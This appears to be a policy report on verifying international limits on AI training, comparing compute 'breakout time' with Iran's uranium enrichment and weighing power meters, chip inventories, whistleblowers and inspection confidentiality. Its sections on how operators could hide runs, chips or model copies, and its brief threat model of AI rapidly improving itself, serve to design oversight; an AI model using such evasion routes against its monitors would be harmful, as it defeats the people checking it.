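Like a stock of enriched uranium, a trained model contains work that the operator does not have to repeat. In both cases, an operator can do most of the work needed for a breakout without breaking any rule. Suppose an agreement limits a model's total training to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer stops at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Reaching the limit would take another 2.9 days on the example cluster, or seven hours on the faster chips.

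An engineer who knows the size and enrichment level of a uranium stock and the plant's capacity can calculate how long it would take to produce weapons-grade uranium. No similar formula exists for how much more training would make a permitted AI model dangerous. Another 10% of pretraining might change little, while a short period of reinforcement learning might add an important ability.

Model weights are also easy to copy, and 100 billion of them fit on an ordinary drive. Using uranium for a bomb reduces the stock, so inspectors can look for a shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original intact. An operator could hand over or delete the declared copy and keep another.

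*AI breakout time*, an essay that proposes modeling an AI pause on the Iran deal, contrasts AI development, which speeds up because models already help researchers develop their successors, with uranium enrichment, in which each pound takes the same effort. That is true of successive pounds at a fixed enrichment level, but the separative work formula shows that progress toward weapons grade also gets easier near the end. This is because the operator has less material left to process, rather than better tools as in AI development.

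The essay suggests destroying the weights of the most advanced models to lengthen the breakout time, much as Iran could dilute its uranium. This could set developers back only to the level of the best models anyone can download, which the essay places six to eight months behind the leading closed models. It would also be hard to verify unless inspectors could rule out hidden copies.

### Published estimates for AI

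The few published figures for AI mostly measure time to a capability instead of time to a number of operations. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled a pause between two countries in which the one behind secretly resumes work. Its progress comes from its own research and from ideas that spread from the leader. If the speed of its own research is constant, it catches up with the paused leader in

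*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap between the countries, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research and *δ* the fraction of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. Borrowing helps less as the gap narrows, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. A follower six months behind needs 12 months if it started out getting about 80% of its progress from borrowed ideas.

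In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as computing grows and models improve. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and computing doubles every six months. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Taking ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough if the violation began at the start of the pause, but too slow if it began a year later.

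Gan also calculated that, in the example, a 32% chance of detection within the catch-up time would deter cheating, because a caught cheater loses much of the benefit. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that cared mainly about preventing a breakout would want a much higher chance of detection. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to have the same chance of detecting cheating. At the assumed cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile for the countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months.

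Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The original lag and catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no data support the model's values for winning or surviving. A pause that lets the stock of chips grow will tend to shorten the breakout time, and this mechanism is more convincing than the dates.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion with much shorter times. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause improvements in AI software while building more computing capacity. The paper considers what would happen if a country broke the deal and used AI to improve AI in a rapid feedback loop.

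This calculation relies on the project's estimate that ten times as much computing would make this loop about five times faster. Computing grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so the loop would run 5<sup>2</sup> = 25 times faster in 2033 and 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 times faster in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

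These figures assume that a guessed relationship holds across a 10,000-fold increase in computing. It might not, since experiments that have to run one after another, for example, could slow the loop considerably. But even if the times were ten times longer, they would be less than five months in 2033 and about six days in 2040, so the warning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

*AI breakout time* sets a target of two to three years before AI could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out an attack with a biological weapon. The target is this long because the estimate could easily be wrong, and if a supposed three years turned out to be one, there would still be time to respond. Unrestricted developers are, by the essay's guess, only one to two years from fully self-improving AI, so meeting the target would require destroying existing model weights or severely restricting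 chips.

### Time to notice and time to respond

Occasional inspections could easily miss the shortest breakouts. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* makes this point about inspectors who visit data centers periodically. If they came on 12 random days a year, the chances of a visit during the breakout would be:

| Activity | Time taken | Chance of at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
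| Bomb material from natural uranium, Iran in late 2024 | 5.5 months | Over 99.9% |
| Bomb material from 60% uranium, Iran in late 2024 | 1 week | 21% |
| Training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, chips in the example | 29 days | 63% |
| The same run, chips at Lucid's rate | 2.9 days | 9% |

Inspectors may also visit a facility without detecting the prohibited use, especially in a data center, where the machines look the same whatever they are running. Even a well-timed visit might come when the prohibited work is nearly finished. Albright and colleagues add that the IAEA might not have detected a week-long breakout promptly if Iran had delayed the inspectors' access.

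The IAEA's one-month timeliness goal for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is also much longer than that breakout. The 2015 deal allowed daily access and continuous enrichment monitoring, and verifying AI activity would require something comparable. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter detected 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. That would leave four weeks to stop a 29-day run, but only about two days to stop a 2.9-day run. If the disguise nearly doubled the computation, as in their small experiment, the time left would be nearly eight weeks for the longer run and about five days for the shorter one.

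Governments need time to act on an alarm. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year goal for Iran was meant to allow an international response. Confirming a violation, consulting allies and agreeing on sanctions could easily take months. Cutting a data center's power is much faster, but only if the operator's government agrees or another government is prepared to use force.

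Plan A tries to shorten the response time by having the United States and China place most of their data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that governments would destroy them quickly, because they would also be destroying much of their own economies' computing. A few days of hesitation could give the violator time to finish the prohibited work or copy its model weights elsewhere.

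A violator may also leave an agreement openly, as Iran did in stages. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake it or be on course to do so. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how quickly a new rival could build a data center. Unless the limits stayed in force during the notice period, the withdrawing party could use that time to complete several runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on existing chips.

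An agreement could instead try to guarantee a long breakout time by limiting chips, as the Iran deal limited centrifuges. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take a year, an operator could have no more than about 8,000 of the example's chips, or 800 of the faster ones, which would fill only 11 racks. Companies could not serve their customers with so few, so an agreement that allowed large commercial data centers would depend on continuous monitoring and a response within days.

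Missing the deadline has different consequences in the two cases. Weapons-grade uranium is a physical object that a state still has to turn into a weapon, and others may be able to find or destroy it. A newly trained model may also need weeks or months of reinforcement learning and testing before it is useful, but once its weights have left the data center, shutting down the chips that trained it won't remove them.

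## What would verification of AI data centers require?

A training run that takes three days leaves no time to negotiate access once someone becomes suspicious. Governments would need records, sensors and inspection rights in place beforehand, along with an agreed definition of a violation. None of the methods described so far is reliable enough to verify compliance on its own, so most proposals combine several.

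### A rule precise enough to check

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and failing to declare one would be a violation. Developers could still train larger models, but each country would have warning of the other's progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a much stricter draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI.

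A duty to declare large training runs is easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous models, because inspectors who find an undeclared run don't have to judge what the model is for. Similarly, the IAEA's finding against Iran over the Fordow enrichment plant didn't depend on what Iran intended to use the plant for.

The agreement would still have to define how to count operations, including whether 8-bit operations count the same as 16-bit ones, how to add up a run divided among several companies, and whether generating text during reinforcement learning counts as part of the run. In the earlier example, generation took a quarter of the operations, so leaving it out would let a developer do a third more computing under the same limit.

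An agreement should also treat obstruction as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may see only a refusal to cooperate and never the forbidden activity itself, and that an agreement could define such a refusal as a violation of its procedures.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the number of chips at declared sites.

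Chips can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, so a physical check can be quick. If an operator had secretly moved 4,000 of a data center's 100,000 declared chips elsewhere, inspectors who checked 75 of the declared chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. Missing chips are much easier to detect than missing plutonium at a reprocessing plant, where measurement error can hide several bombs' worth. But a chip count gives only the site's capacity, and inspectors would still have to find out how the operator was using it.

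### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six methods for checking that use. They think a full version of each method could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. The table adds weaknesses described in earlier sections, and its last column is an inference from how the methods work.

| Layer | What it offers | How it could fail | What could cover the failure |
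|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed record of what ran | Someone tampers with the chips, or they are too old to have the features | Meters and taps outside the chips |
| Network taps | Data to compare with the declared work | The operator adds an untapped cable, or keeps the results inside the servers | Inspectors who trace the cables; power meters |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-execution | A check on the total computing | The operator saves power on declared work and spends it on hidden work | Chip records and network taps |
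| Whistleblower programs | Reports from people who know of a violation | Few people know, or all of them stay loyal | The three technical layers |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff lie convincingly | Records to compare with their answers |
| National intelligence | Information about sites nobody declared | An agency can't show others its evidence | An inspection of the suspected site |

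The technical layers need hardware that the operator can't secretly alter. Ansari argues for the standard that the IAEA applies to its seals, under which tampering can be possible but must leave visible evidence. Ansari compares three designs for chips that count their own operations. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already in NVIDIA's H100, but the chip's built-in software can reach those counters, so they offer the least protection against a dishonest operator. The second puts a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure. The third scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

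The chance that a whistleblower reports a secret training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 100 people knew and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten people, it would be 18%. Frontier runs have usually needed a large staff, but as AI systems take over more of the engineering, a developer may be able to tell fewer people.

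Combining layers also combines their false alarms. Suppose three independent layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one detects the violation would be 87.5%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to about 3%. Requiring two alarms would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.03%, but detection would fall back to 50%. Inspectors could reasonably investigate after one alarm and make an accusation only after two. These figures would be too optimistic if one trick could defeat two of the layers, for example by exploiting a flaw in a part that both use.

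### Time and cost

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most careful estimate of when such a system could be ready. They assumed difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites, rapid progress in algorithms, and a treaty that covered even secret military computing. Under those conditions, they judged that rules on data center computing could not yet be verified but could be after about five years of serious effort. That effort would include building simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides could trust.

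| Component | Readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Possible with relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Available now | Ansari |
| Building power readings | Available now for rough detection | Ansari |
| Rules on data center computing as a whole | About five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
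| Operation counters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |

Even if chip companies started work at the end of 2026, built-in counters would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari finds that, of 20 hardware mechanisms, those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Equipment outside the chips could arrive sooner, because operators could add some versions to existing data centers.

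The rule itself might not last that long. If computing power keeps growing at the rate given earlier, a run that takes 29 days now will take about two hours in five years. A system designed around today's threshold would then have to detect very short jobs, or the parties would have to raise the threshold and accept that better algorithms would have made the permitted runs more powerful.

Cost estimates are rough. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, including the disruption to operators. The estimate assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules, and it leaves out the cost of developing and making the monitoring hardware. Baker thought research could keep the total close to that of nuclear safeguards, but expected governments to be less willing to pay while AI security remained a low priority.

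### Finding undeclared data centers

Meters cover only the sites where they are installed, so a verifier would need chip records, intelligence and observation from a distance to find hidden sites.

The chip records would have to be extremely complete. If inspectors could trace 99.5% of 10 million chips, the other 50,000 would be enough for ten sites of the size that worried Scher and Thiergart. At the speed of the example chips, those 50,000 working together could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. Some of the missing chips would have broken or been scrapped, so the gap would be hard to interpret, as it is for nuclear inspectors when plutonium is unaccounted for.

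Satellites can find large construction projects, and infrared images can reveal the heat from a data center. Ansari lists both heat and electricity use as possible signs of undeclared computing. A small site would be much harder to pick out. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 5,000 would draw 7.5 megawatts, less than 1% of the power of a one-gigawatt data center, and many other kinds of industry could produce the same heat. Miles Brundage, who contributed to both the six-layer study and the Oxford report, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the ten largest data centers may be very feasible to track, but the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still.

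The verifier would then need a right to visit suspected sites. Baker reports that national intelligence agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips about undeclared nuclear sites, and that the Additional Protocol makes those tips politically much easier to follow up. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would have the same weakness as the IAEA's earlier system.

### What inspections could give away

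The readings used to detect a forbidden training run can also reveal a company's or a government's secrets. A power meter that detects the pattern of training also records how long each step takes, when a run starts and how often it fails. Network records can show how busy a service is even if the operator encrypts the content. Daley warns that a series of such reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments and the reliability of a country's computing infrastructure. The other side could also store the data and analyze it later with better AI.

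Re-execution carries a greater risk of exposing secrets because it requires the weights, the code and the training data. At centrifuge plants, negotiators could protect the machines' designs and still let inspectors see the pipes, but in a data center, the file inspectors need to verify what a job did may be the company's most valuable secret.

Repeating the work on a trusted cluster would limit how much information is exposed, because only the result would leave the cluster. Baker and colleagues envisage small clusters for this, while Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides would verify.

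A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. A verifier who received one result a day would learn no more than 365 bits a year, while a model with 100 billion weights contains about 1.6 trillion bits at two bytes per weight. The verifier could not feasibly steal the model this way, but if allowed to choose the tests, might learn a few important facts, such as whether the model could carry out a particular cyberattack.

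All of this depends on the cluster being secure. Both sides would have to inspect its hardware and software for hidden ways to leak data, and each would worry that the other had supplied a compromised part. Cankaya's design gives each side and a third party their own separate clusters. This reduces the need to agree on one supplier, but all three clusters still handle the secret data.

### When more assurance means more exposure

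Daley argues that confidentiality and verification can conflict even as the technology improves. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may collect. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more secrets, so the fear of spying grows. Better AI analysis could speed up this cycle because it finds more violations and extracts more secrets from the same data.

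The 1963 test-ban talks show how such a dispute can end. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

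Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The studies of power measurement could lead to a similar argument. An opponent of an AI agreement could cite the theoretical limit on hidden computing, and a supporter could reply that the researchers hid far less when they tried to cheat. Both would be correct, and a government would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

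Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole system facing a hostile state. Daley also recommends joint tests before governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban, and the work for AI would have to move much faster.

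By contrast, the AI Frontiers essay on a slowdown proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and have read-only access to code, messages and computing records. The essay argues that this would need no new technology. It accepts that inspectors would see company secrets, but argues that the companies would lose little because employees and hackers already leak them.

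Human inspectors could be used sooner than sensors, and they would help with experiments and reinforcement learning, which are hard to interpret from power use. If they could read the research plans, they would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden project. But the argument that inspectors add little risk because secrets already leak applies best to trade secrets. Military and intelligence agencies may use the same data centers, and they would hardly accept foreign inspectors just because a company has already lost some of its code.

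The essay compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. According to Baker, those inspections mostly involved simple measurements. Unlike counting warheads, which doesn't teach an inspector how to build one, reading a company's code could teach a rival how the company trains its model.

Baker gives a better reason to think governments might compromise. Nearly all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Governments have accepted serious exposure when they thought the danger was great enough. Daley's cycle could plausibly make talks fail, but it would matter less after a frightening accident than when most politicians saw AI mainly as a race to win.

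### An IAEA for AI

Someone would have to receive the evidence and act on it. Daley proposes a technical secretariat run jointly by the parties, with a rapid procedure for disputed cases and penalties that start with extra inspections and could extend to lost market access. The response would have to be fast, so the agreement could require an operator to pause a suspicious job until inspectors had checked it, though every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work. Some chip-based systems could also shut down the chips remotely, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown to prevent abuse.

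Many people have suggested using the IAEA as a model for this body. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matched 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions and discussed three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public database of news, research, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
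| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish more about their computing and outside audits | Medium | Companies would have to agree |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data center | Low | It needs a body with the power to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and its analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking entries for the countries they cover. A similar database for AI data centers would be cheap and could help find undeclared sites. But inspectors couldn't learn what a chip was doing from any of these three tools. The hardware list comes closest, because it would show how much computing capacity they had to account for.

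Krawec also recommends copying how the IAEA compares what states report, what its inspectors find and what it learns elsewhere. This method doesn't depend on radioactivity, so it should transfer well. An operator that falsified its computing records would also have to make them agree with its electricity bills, chip purchases and staff accounts.

Brundage supports an IAEA for AI and thinks the comparison is better than many people believe. Such a body would need access to the largest data centers and a reputation for neutrality. He thinks chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because only TSMC makes the most advanced chips and only ASML makes the machines it needs, while there are nine nuclear powers. Baker likewise concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

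AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no essential ingredient that governments can control as they control plutonium and enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. The essay describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel and argues that smuggling, new chipmakers and better algorithms would undermine a similar cartel for chips.

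AI is widely used, so false alarms are a serious problem for workload checks. Checks are still possible because an agreement could cover only the largest runs and exempt most uses.

The argument about ingredients is weaker here. IAEA inspectors check uranium that states hold legally, and inspectors at AI data centers could likewise check chips without restricting who buys them. But they would need to know where the chips were, so smuggling would damage even a system meant only for monitoring. TSMC's dominance in chipmaking makes chips easier to track for now, but it would help less if China made more of its own chips and kept the production records secret.

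The value of AI increases gradually with computing, so a run slightly over the limit may be little more dangerous than one slightly under it. Missing a small violation would then be less serious than missing one bomb's worth of plutonium. But the gradual increase also means that nobody can identify an amount of computing that clearly marks the danger, as a significant quantity does for nuclear material.

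Verification in both fields has a limit that Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium much more easily than they could learn whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. In AI, they might know where every large data center was but not whether a company had disabled an important safety feature. Identifying workloads is also part of the last mile. The preparation that Baker called for in 2023 is still far from complete, but his historical evidence favors starting before it is, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards, for example, covered only research reactors before they expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

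Iran also shows that a good inspection body can't always prevent an attack. Brundage notes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings.

### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement in force provides for international inspection of AI workloads. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but what they have announced so far is much more modest than inspection.

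In September 2026 the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to White House and Chinese State Council statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had started, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments could use the channel to help investigate a suspicious training run, but it gives neither the right to inspect a data center.

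Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human taking part. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

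This promise would be harder to verify than a limit on training. Harack and colleagues rated detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they studied. They judged that only limited verification would be possible, even after five years of work. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but a human's part in a military decision may leave no evidence that a rival could inspect.

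The two countries are also still competing over the hardware that inspectors would need to count. AsiaOne reports that, in the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few of the NVIDIA chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, American and Taiwanese sales records will cover a shrinking share of its computing, and an inventory will depend more on China's willingness to share its own factories' records.

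In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the missing tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to the AI Frontiers essay on a slowdown. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Technical work could start without a treaty. Daley suggests that each country could first test for itself what monitoring systems detect and what information they leak, or that independent scientists could do so unofficially.
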